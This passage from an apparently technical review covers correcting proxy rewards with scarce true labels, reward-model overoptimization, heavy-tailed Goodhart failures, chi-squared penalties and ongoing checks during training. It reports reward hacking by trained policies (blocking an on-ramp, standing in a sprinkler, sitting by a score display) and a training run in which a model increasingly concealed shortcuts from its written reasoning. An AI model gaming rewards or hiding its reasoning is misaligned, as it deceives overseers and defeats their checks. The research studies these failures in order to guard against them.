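| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align again came first in every row. But the first teacher agreed with people on 82% of pairs, while the model trained with its help agreed with them on only 76%, so a team with that teacher would do better to use it as the reward model. The second teacher was less accurate than the first but produced a better student, which suggests that chance variation between training runs can shift results by at least a couple of points.

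The last row has the strangest result. Adding labels from an untrained scoring layer raised accuracy by 5 points, although the layer agreed with people no more often than chance. Frankel and colleagues say that the weights shift back towards labels only when the teacher is poor. That could explain why ABC-Align avoided the harm caused by pooling, but it would only return accuracy to 66%, not raise it to 71%. The choice of test pairs is also unlikely to explain the gain, because with 2,000 pairs the standard error of each accuracy is about 1 point.

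The useless labels may have reduced overfitting. The scoring layer had about 3,000 parameters and only about 3,900 true labels to learn from, so it could fit noise in the sample. Labels unrelated to people's preferences pull the predicted reward gaps towards zero, much as a standard penalty on large parameters does. The gain is more likely to come from the lower weight on the true labels than from the unlabelled answers showing which kinds of answer are common, because PP-SSL had the same answers and gained nothing. A direct test would compare ABC-Align with labels-only training that includes a well-chosen penalty or stops earlier. If the gap disappeared, reduced overfitting might also explain some of the gain in the other rows.

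### Results for trained policies

The same gradient can train a language model without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, raises the model's probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other, measured against a fixed reference copy. Frankel and colleagues used it to train all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 pairs. In the pairs without true labels, they again flipped the preference at random 10% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model favoured the answer marked as preferred in the original data, on held-out pairs.

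| True labels | Labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

ABC-Align did better with 5% true labels than labels-only training did with 30%. This measure depends only on the order of the two answers, so the point about random flips applies here too. The measure doesn't show whether the model writes better answers.

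The third application was GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. The model solved school mathematics problems. A program checked its answers to the labelled questions, and a noisy reward model graded its answers to all questions. The policy writes new answers at every step, so the best weights can change quickly. ABC-Align therefore re-estimates B, C and the variances from each batch and puts them into the formula for the best a and b. It also converts each set of rewards into advantages separately, because mixing the rewards first and then dividing by their standard deviation would give a different gradient.

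Accuracy on held-out problems was 72.1% with 5% of questions labelled and 75.2% with 30% labelled. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and the other methods scored lower still. This is better evidence than the DPO result because the score depends on answers the trained model wrote itself.

### Human labels on another model's answers

So far, labelled and unlabelled examples have come from the same source. Often a team has human preferences for an older model's answers and wants to use them to correct an AI judge's opinions of a newer model's answers. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed a debiased version of DPO for this case, called DB-DPO. Its loss is

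average loss with the judge's labels on the new pairs
− average of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label) on the old pairs

Without w, this is the corrected estimate with λ = 1, applied to the loss. The factor w makes the old pairs representative of the new ones. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, it is

w = [ p_new(y₁)/p_old(y₁) ] × [ p_new(y₂)/p_old(y₂) ]

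where p_new and p_old are the probabilities with which the two models write each answer.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of pairs with long answers and 5% of pairs with short ones. Long pairs make up 20% of the old data and 80% of the new. The judge's average error rate is then 8% on the old pairs and 17% on the new ones, so an unweighted correction based on the old pairs would remove less than half of the error on the new ones. Weighting long pairs by 4 and short ones by 0.25 gives 0.2 × 4 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% = 17%, which matches the error rate on the new pairs. But the few long pairs now dominate the average, so 200 human labels are only about as informative as 62 equally weighted ones.

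Exact weights can be unusable for real text because small differences in word probabilities multiply. If the new model gives each of 100 words a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the ratio for one answer is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 130, and for a pair of such answers it is about 17,000. Xia and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell old pairs from new ones and derived the weights from its predictions.

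DB-DPO was tested on three tasks, each with a deliberately biased judge. In the first, the model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the judge tended to favour the answer listed first. In the second, it summarized posts, and the judge favoured long summaries. In the third, it answered users, and the judge favoured answers it would have been likely to write itself. The judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. The target labels covered 20% of the data. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won.

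| Task | DPO on pooled labels | DB-DPO | DPO on clean labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed about 30% to 55% of the gap between pooling and clean labels. On summaries, with 10% target labels, it won 73.4% of comparisons, slightly more than pooling won with 30%. The dialogue result is less certain because each figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. Each figure also comes from one trained model, so the margins don't include variation between training runs.

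A sentiment model supplied the target labels for the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks, so none came from people. Haiku also judged the table's final results for those two tasks, so the gains there show closer agreement with Haiku. When a second model not used in training judged the same outputs, DB-DPO's lead over pooling was somewhat smaller, at 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue.

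The main comparisons also don't include a model trained on only the 20% of target labels. With balanced labels, 63% agreement corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.26. At that correlation, a correction with λ = 1 gives a noisier estimate of an average than the target labels alone. A language model's gradients may correlate more strongly than the labels, so DB-DPO could still be better than training on the target labels alone. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because DB-DPO only beat training on a pooled set in which most labels came from a poor judge.

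The weighting itself contributed little. On summaries, setting all the weights to 1 lowered DB-DPO's win rate from 74.6% to 74.0%, a change within the margin of error. Either the judge made similar mistakes on old and new pairs, or the classifier's weights captured only part of the difference between them.

Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answer to a reference model's answer. DPO assumes that each answer has a reward and that the gap between two answers' rewards determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. DIPO doesn't need this assumption. It averages the judge's opinions over freshly written answers, subtracts the judge's weighted error on the human-labelled pairs, and trains the policy to raise the result, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The weights now depend on the policy and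 change as it learns, so the program keeps them between 0.8 and 1.25. In the example with long and short answers, this limit would reduce the estimated error rate from 17% to 8.2%, almost the unweighted figure. A little bias was again worth accepting, because the looser limits that Xia and colleagues tried gave worse results.

DIPO raised the win rate on summaries from 65.6% for its pooled-label baseline to 69.8%, but the second judge rated it slightly worse than that baseline. A variant called DIPO+, which adds another estimate of the same preference based on the target labels alone, reached 75.8%. Only part of this improvement can come from better use of the labels. As Xia and colleagues point out, adding a second copy of the goal doubles its weight relative to the penalty, so the policy can move further from the reference model. A fair comparison would halve the penalty for plain DIPO.

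### Steadier updates from a rough simulator

The proxy can also be a whole simulated episode. Many reinforcement learning programs estimate a *policy gradient*, which tells them how to change the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The estimate is noisy because it depends on the luck of a few episodes. In Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, a small number of episodes in the real environment are combined with many in a rough simulator:

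Z = X_real + c (X_sim − average X_sim)

The program differentiates X to get one episode's contribution to the policy gradient. This is the corrected average again, with simulated episodes in place of ratings, so it is unbiased and its variance depends on the correlation between real and simulated episodes.

To make that correlation high, the program starts each simulated episode in the same state as a real one and reuses the random numbers that determined the policy's actions. If the policy pushed a robot's leg harder than usual at the third step in reality, it does so in the simulation too. The two episodes can still diverge afterwards because the environments respond differently. This method needs to reset the simulator only at the start of an episode, while Hemo and colleagues' method, described earlier, resets it at every real step.

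Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. The "real" version of each had different gravity or friction from the simulator, and the program could use only 100 real steps per update but up to 100 times as many simulated ones. On two of the robots, the method did significantly better than training on real data alone in all eight settings with mild or moderate differences. No rival method was as consistent, although some got much higher returns when the simulated data happened to be useful. On the third robot, where simulated data tended to be harmful, the method did about as well as training on real data alone across the same range of differences.

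The two competing methods used simulated episodes as training data, after adjusting their rewards for unrealistic behaviour, which exposed these methods to the simulator's errors. In 2 of the 39 settings, the unbiased method's typical final return was less than half of what real data alone achieved. The same was true in 4 settings for one competing method, 12 for the other, and 13 for training only in the simulator. Removing the bias protected the policy from the simulator's errors but also limited the gain. The advantage was clear with 100 or 200 real steps per update and mostly disappeared above 500, where there was less variance left to remove. When gravity was five times as strong in reality as in the simulator, the correlation and the benefit both fell to nearly zero.

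A final test reversed every reward in the simulator. A robot trained in that simulator learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. The combined method still did much better than training on real data alone, because a strong negative correlation is as useful as an equally strong positive one.

### Learners that supply their own answers

The ratings, judges and simulators above came from outside the learner, but a model can also fill in missing answers itself by majority vote, as it did in experiments where Wang and colleagues saw training collapse. Suppose a model answers a question nine times, each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and all the wrong answers are the same. The majority is then right 73% of the time, so training usually makes the right answer more common. If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong 73% of the time, and training usually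 makes the mistake more common.

Average accuracy can still rise at first if the model starts above 50% on most questions. But the same parameters produce all the answers, so a faulty method that wins the vote on one question can spread to others. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would receive the maximum reward. This collapse is hard to reverse with GRPO. Once all the answers to a question are the same, they all receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Supplying the correct answer then changes nothing, because no answer in the group matches it.

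TraPO (December 2025) and GeoMin (June 2026) use a small labelled set to decide which of the model's guesses to trust. The simplest filter of this kind relies on how many answers agree. Suppose a team has 10,000 questions and correct answers to a random 1,000 of them. The model answers each question eight times, and the labelled questions show how often the majority is right:

| Answers in agreement | Share of questions | Majority right | Wrong guesses among the 9,000 unlabelled |
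|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 40% | 95% | 180 |
| 5 or 6 | 30% | 75% | 675 |
| 4 or fewer | 30% | 40% | 1,620 |

If the team trains only on the first group, it uses 3,600 guesses, of which 180 are wrong. Without the filter, it would use all 9,000 guesses, including 2,475 wrong ones. The filter removes most of the mistakes, but it also removes the questions from which the model could learn most, and the model learns nothing from a guess when all eight answers agree.

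The filter also keeps the 180 wrong guesses, and with ten times as many questions it would keep 1,800. Frankel and colleagues contrast such methods, which treat whatever passes the filter as correct, with their own, which uses labels to measure how far the proxy shifts the gradient. A correction can cancel that shift on average, including the part due to confident mistakes, but it doesn't identify which guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess still pushes the model towards a wrong answer on its own question, and the labelled questions counteract this only to the extent that they involve similar mistakes.

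A team can combine the two. It gives each question a guessed gradient, which is zero if the filter rejects the guess, and then computes

average guessed gradient on the unlabelled questions
+ average of (true gradient − guessed gradient) on the labelled questions

This gradient estimate is unbiased for the full set of questions, no matter which ones the filter rejects, as long as the questions to label are chosen at random and the filter treats labelled and unlabelled questions alike. The model learns from rejected questions only through their labels. A better filter lowers the variance by making the guessed gradients closer to the true ones.

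Repeated training on the same labelled questions undermines both approaches. The guesses on those questions look reliable and the measured correction shrinks towards zero, as with a reward model that has memorized its labels. Agreement also rises during training whether or not the answers are right, so a group of questions with a 95% success rate at the start may have a much lower one later. The team can detect this drop only with labelled questions held out of training.

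## Why optimizing a proxy makes its errors grow

The 200 doubly scored calls show how ratings relate to true scores under the current policy. Training moves the policy towards calls with high ratings, whether the ratings are high because the operator did well or because they are wrong.

### The best of 100 calls

Suppose the company takes 100 random calls and picks the one with the highest rating as an example for new operators. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 100 values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen call's rating is therefore about 25 points above the average rating of 72, or 97, but its expected true score is only 0.6 × 25 ≈ 15 points above the average true score of 70, or 85. The company knows that ratings run 2 points too high on average, so it subtracts 2 and estimates the call's true score at 95, which is 10 points above the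 expected true score.

The remaining 10 points come from errors specific to each call. Over all calls these errors average zero, but calls with high ratings tend to have positive ones. Of every point by which a rating exceeds the average, 0.6 points reflect a better call and 0.4 points are error. When both signals have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the overstatement left after subtracting the average gap is

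(1 − ρ) × σ × m_n

where m_n is the expected highest of n standard normal values. It is 1.54 for 10 calls, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000, so the overstatement grows from 6 to 10 to 15 points. The ratings are as accurate as before, but a wider search finds larger errors.

A straight-line prediction avoids this particular mistake. The line 70 + 0.6 × (rating − 72) gives 85 for the winner, which is right on average, because choosing calls by their ratings doesn't change the average true score of calls with a given rating. But the line has to extend beyond the labelled data, because the highest rating is typically about 27 points above average among 200 labelled calls and 38 points above average among 10,000 calls.

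Training a policy also produces new kinds of call, in addition to changing which calls the company picks. The old line may be wrong for these new calls even at familiar ratings, as it was for the apologetic script. A correction fitted to the old policy's calls therefore can't be trusted for a policy selected partly using the ratings.

More calls per script wouldn't solve this. Suppose the company tries 100 scripts whose average true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the gap between rating and true score varies independently between scripts by the same amount. Even with unlimited ratings for each script, the winner's average rating would be about 7 points above the mean of all the scripts. Half of that lead would come from a higher true score and half from a gap that inflates the rating.

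### A small average error can hide a large loss

People usually trust a reward model if its average error is low on held-out calls from the old policy. That average gives little weight to anything the old policy rarely did. Suppose an operator promises a full refund on one call in 10,000. The reward model predicts a true score of 90 for such calls, but the expert would give 40. The squared error is 2,500, which adds only 2,500/10,000 = 0.25 to a mean squared error of about 64. A random sample of 200 labeled calls has a 98% chance of including no such call.

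A policy that maximizes the predictions promises a refund on every call. If ordinary calls average 70, the policy's predicted average rises to 90 while its true average falls to 40. This mistake barely affected the model's error on the old calls, but the error on the new policy's calls is 50 points.

If the reward model's mean squared error on the old policy's calls is ε, its error for an action that makes up a share q of those calls can be as large as √(ε/q). To guarantee an error below 5 points on the refund calls, the company would need ε below 25 × 0.0001 = 0.0025. 200 labels are far too few to achieve that, so a low average error can't by itself rule out a large loss.

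### The curve of rising and falling reward

To study how much optimization is too much, researchers need a measure of how far a policy has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the starting policy π₀ to the new policy π:

K = Σ π(x) ln( π(x)/π₀(x) )

The sum runs over everything the policy might produce, and K is zero if the two policies are the same. Developers often have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which is called best-of-n. Its divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for the best of 100.

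The standard early experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Measuring small changes in quality takes a great many human judgments, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for training proxy reward models, and it also scored the results when they optimized against those proxies. True reward first rose and then fell, both with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in true reward with

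R(d) = d(α − β ln d), where d = √K

and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times as far, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at a divergence of 20 and is no better than at the start by 148.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the true reward. The formula fitted their results with half the error of a quadratic in K, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so their data support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact shape. Correcting for answer length did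 not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Ye and Benton also saw over-optimization in their training runs.

The original experiment left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal values with standard deviation σ. They proved that with M comparisons between pairs of answers, no method can gain more than

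σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The first limit explains why reward rises with the square root of the divergence. At K = 3.6 it allows 2.69 standard deviations, slightly more than the 2.51 that someone would gain by picking the best of 100 answers with perfect knowledge of the true scores.

The second limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If pM is 1,000, the gain can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations, and ten times as many comparisons raise this only to 4.5. The divergence worth using grows like ln(pM). Since the divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons make it worth choosing among roughly ten times as many answers. Choosing among more than that adds risk without raising the limit.

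To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true scores and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward as n increased to 8,192. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so that test can't distinguish between the two. Curves in √M and M fitted much worse, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they don't show whether the same law holds when training changes the model.

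### When a few errors are enormous

In the normal example, the true score of the chosen call keeps rising as the company searches more calls. That changes if rare errors can be very large. Suppose one call in 1,000 has a faulty record with a rating so high that the company always chooses that call, and these calls are otherwise average. The chance that none of n calls has a faulty record is 0.999ⁿ, and the expected gain from selection is multiplied by that chance.

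| Calls to choose from | Rating gain without faults | True gain without faults | True gain with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 0.0 |

With faults, the gain peaks at about 150 calls and then disappears. The faults are unrelated to quality, and a check of 200 random labels would probably miss them.

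Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They write the proxy as true reward plus error and ask whether the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Errors whose probability falls like a power of t, such as 1/t³, have heavy tails, while normally distributed errors have light ones.

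Developers usually try to limit over-optimization by penalizing the proxy reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, so that a small improvement doesn't justify a large change. The theorem shows why this can fail. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, then for any target proxy reward, however high, and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, such a policy's true reward approaches a level no better than the starting policy's as the divergence shrinks to zero.

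The proof constructs a policy that produces an extreme error on a small share of episodes and otherwise behaves as before. Suppose errors above t have probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion episodes. A policy that raises their share to 1% increases the average error by at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points. Its divergence is about

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000000001) − 0.01 ≈ 0.15

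If the policy instead produces errors above a million on one episode in 100,000, the average error still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, a 10-point rise would require a divergence of at least 67. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare an outcome originally was, while a heavy-tailed error can grow much faster.

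The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, and that this could still raise the true reward. They worry more about training that holds the divergence fixed, where making the rare errors more extreme may raise the proxy more easily than improving the answers does.

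They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for text with an unusually high score, but found nothing a policy could exploit with little divergence. Producing the best find 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but a stronger search might find text that is easier to exploit.

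A reward with an upper limit, such as a rating on a fixed scale, has no heavy tail, which rules out this failure. But a limit is harmful when the true reward has extreme values, as it does for a program that trades shares. If its designers limit the reward, it gives the program no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the limit.

### A correlation that holds only under the old policy

The refund-call example doesn't require a heavy tail, only an action that the old policy rarely took. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. It defines a proxy as a signal that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes signals that were never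 related to the true reward and policies that merely improve less than hoped.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But a policy trained only on average speed blocks a motorway's on-ramp, so the cars already on the motorway speed up while those on the ramp wait indefinitely.

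Laidlaw and colleagues then derived a lower limit on the change in true reward. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. It is the average of μ_new/μ_base − 1 under the new policy, where μ is how often a policy visits a given state and takes a given action there.

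The bound follows from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward and √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Moving to a new policy reweights the old states and actions. A change of size χ² can shift the average of any quantity with a standard deviation of 1 by at most √χ². In the worst case, the whole change goes into raising the error. Any proxy gain beyond what this adds must come from the true reward.

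For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. With the help line's correlation of 0.6, choosing the better of two calls guarantees a gain of at least 1.7 points, compared with an expected gain of 3.4 if the scores are normal. The best of three guarantees at least 2.2 points. By the best of eight, no gain is guaranteed, and for the best of 100 the formula allows a loss of 52 points, whereas normal scores would give a gain of 15. A correlation measured on the old calls therefore supports only mild optimization, unless the company knows more about the errors.

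To make the guarantee as large as possible, the learner maximizes

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²)

where σ_proxy is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The stronger the correlation, the smaller the penalty.

The refund example shows how the chi-squared penalty differs from a KL penalty. Suppose the operator can only choose between promising a refund and handling the call as usual. If training subtracts 2 points per unit of KL divergence, the best policy promises a refund on 69% of calls. Doubling the penalty lowers that to 1.5%, so the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight. For the chi-squared penalty, the reward model's predictions have a standard deviation of 6, so λ is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Raising the refund share to a adds about 20a to the average prediction but incurs a penalty of about 4.8 × 100a = 480a, so the best policy doesn't raise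 it.

The penalty would do the same if refunds were a good idea. For an action with a predicted advantage of 20 points, it blocks any increase in how often the action is taken unless the old policy took it on at least 6% of calls. A company that relies on this penalty misses most improvements that would come from actions the old policy rarely took.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states that policies reach, as well as the actions they choose. A policy that controls an insulin pump could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, yet after many steps the patient's blood sugar could be far outside the healthy range. A penalty on how far the visited states and actions diverge from the base policy's detects this change. Nobody can calculate that divergence exactly for a complex task, so they trained a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated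 the divergence from its output.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. For a language model that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent. The language model's true score came from a larger reward model and its proxy score from a smaller one.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
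|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy ended up worse than it started without a penalty and better with the chi-squared penalty, although in the pandemic task the improvement was only about a tenth of what training on the true reward achieved. On the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was small compared with the variation between runs. Each penalized result uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A team without many true scores couldn't choose the weight that way and might do worse, though the chi-squared penalty worked over a fairly wide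 range of weights.

### Errors that the learner causes

Selection finds faulty records that would exist whatever the operator did, but other errors appear only because the learner acts on the signal. Paul Christiano gave the example of a game in which moving next to the score display changes the displayed number but not the score. Suppose the labelled episodes come from an old policy that never went near the display. The displayed number equals the score in every episode, so the correlation is 1 and the average gap is zero. No analysis of those episodes could reveal the problem, however many there were. A policy trained to maximize the displayed number could still learn to spend the whole game beside the display.

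With a correlation of 1, the formula for λ sets the chi-squared penalty to zero. The guarantee still holds because it covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that the base policy visits, but a designer has to enforce that restriction separately. The tomato task is a milder case, in which a robot stands in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The base policy occasionally stands there too, so the penalty can discourage doing so. The task resembles the corrupted reward channel of Everitt and colleagues, where an observed reward can't be checked from the state that corrupts it.

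A label from an episode in which the learner stands beside the display is very informative, because it shows a high displayed number together with a low score. Standing there will have the same effect next time, so a learner that can recognize the action can discount the display in those episodes and keep using it in others. Random error isn't tied to an action, so the learner can't discount it this way. But manipulation can also grow with the learner's skill. An operator who gets better at persuading callers may get higher ratings for the same poor work, in which case the size of the error in earlier calls doesn't predict its size in later ones.

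Even a signal meant to catch bad behaviour can lose its value in this way. In October 2026, alongside Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google published an account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

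If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by its wording would have seen a large improvement, even though shortcuts had become more common and harder to detect. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

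### When an imperfect proxy still helps

Optimizing a flawed proxy often does raise the true reward, at least at first. A simple formula shows when. Imagine turning up the strength of optimization η gradually, so that the policy produces each outcome x with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × e^(η × proxy(x))

This is the best possible policy under a KL penalty with weight 1/η. A slight increase in η makes each outcome more or less likely in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below the current average. The resulting change in the average true reward is therefore

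rate of change = covariance of proxy and true reward under the current policy

As a policy is optimized for the proxy, the true reward rises while the two rewards are positively correlated under the current policy, peaks when the correlation reaches zero, and falls once it is negative. The correlation under the starting policy determines only whether the true reward rises or falls at the first step.

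If the two rewards are jointly normal, increasing η shifts their averages but doesn't change their covariance. On the help line, the covariance would stay at 0.6 × 10 × 10 = 60, and the true score would rise for as long as the optimization continued. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result under broader conditions. If the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without bound. The proxy still overstates the gain, but that is acceptable if the only goal is better behaviour.

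The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, yet true reward fell in the 2022 experiment. They suggest that the errors there depended on quality, so the features that wrongly raised the proxy reward also made the answers worse. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be harmful if their spread varies with quality. Suppose ratings are exact for excellent and terrible calls but very noisy for ordinary ones. The highest ratings then belong almost entirely to ordinary calls with large positive errors, so choosing calls with ever higher ratings eventually selects average work.

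A well-calibrated reward model would avoid the problem. In the setting of Aouad and colleagues, the proxy can be an answer's expected true reward given all the comparison data. Any policy based on those data then has an expected true reward equal to its expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other. For unfamiliar actions, such as refund calls with no scores in the data, the model would predict a reward close to typical rather than 90, so optimization would do little to favor them. The calculation relies on correct assumptions about how true rewards are distributed before any data arrive. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee that these assumptions hold.

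The source of the correlation also matters. The help line's correlation of 0.6 is measured across calls, and some of it may come from easy faults and patient callers, which raise both scores but which the operator can't choose. Optimization changes only what the operator does with a given caller. If the operator's only choice is whether to promise a refund, the proxy and the true reward are negatively correlated across that choice from the start, so even mild optimization lowers the true score. To find out whether the ratings are safe to optimize, the company needs true scores for different actions in similar situations, including actions the old policy seldom took.

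## Renewing the true scores during training

Because a correction fitted to the old policy's calls can fail once training has changed the policy, the company has to keep sending new calls to the expert. In practice it repeats a short cycle:

1. Train the policy on the proxy reward for a limited number of steps.
2. Have the expert score a random sample of calls handled by the new version.
3. Compare the average true score with that of earlier versions, and the proxy's predictions with the new true scores.
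4. If the true score is still rising, continue. If not, go back to the best earlier version, and either stop there or retrain the proxy with the new scores and carry on.

The company should measure the proxy's errors on each new batch before training the proxy on it. The true scores remain a fair measure of the policy version that handled the calls, no matter how often the company trains on them.

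### How many true scores a check needs

Suppose the company wants to notice when the average true score has fallen by δ points. With n scores before and n after, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level detects the fall four times in five if

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

where 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With σ = 10 and δ = 2, this comes to about 390 true scores before and 390 after. With 100 before and 100 after, the same test misses about seven in ten 2-point falls. It reaches 80% detection only for falls of about 4 points.

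Without the ratings, the company's 200 existing scores are too few for the "before" side. Even if it knew the new policy's average exactly, the company would detect a 2-point fall only about 81% of the time. If the ratings still correlate at 0.6 with the true scores under both versions, and the company uses them to correct each version's average separately, the 200 old scores and about 350 new ones are enough.

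Testing a language model on the same questions before and after training also saves labels. If the two versions' scores on a question correlate at 0.5, about 200 questions are enough. Scoring the same answer twice is less useful than scoring another answer. If repeated grades of one answer vary with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, that noise makes up about a fifth of the total variance of 100. Grading 100 answers twice gives an average with a variance of 0.9, while grading 200 answers once gives 0.5.

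### Checking again and again

Checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a company checks ten times, the policy never changes and the checks are independent, a 5% test will wrongly report at least one fall about 22% of the time. The chance at each check is 2.5%, since half of the false alarms are apparent rises. Dividing the 5% among the ten checks removes this problem but raises the number of scores needed per check from 390 to about 670.

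Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. If the true score drops by half a point between checks of 100 true scores, each comparison has about a 5% chance of detecting the drop. After ten such drops the policy is 5 points worse, and a comparison with the starting version would have a 94% chance of detecting that.

Comparing with the best version so far causes the opposite error. Among ten equally good versions, each checked with 100 scores, the highest average will be about 1.5 points too high by luck, so the next version will seem worse. The company should therefore score new calls from the version that appears best before using it as the standard or reporting its quality.

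The sample also has to match how the policy will be used. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics, using another model's verdict as the reward. After 50 steps with one of the judge models, accuracy had risen by 13 and 23 percentage points when the trained models sampled their words at random, as in training, but had hardly changed when they always chose the most likely next word. Training had mostly made the sampled answers more like those the models already gave when they always chose the most likely word.

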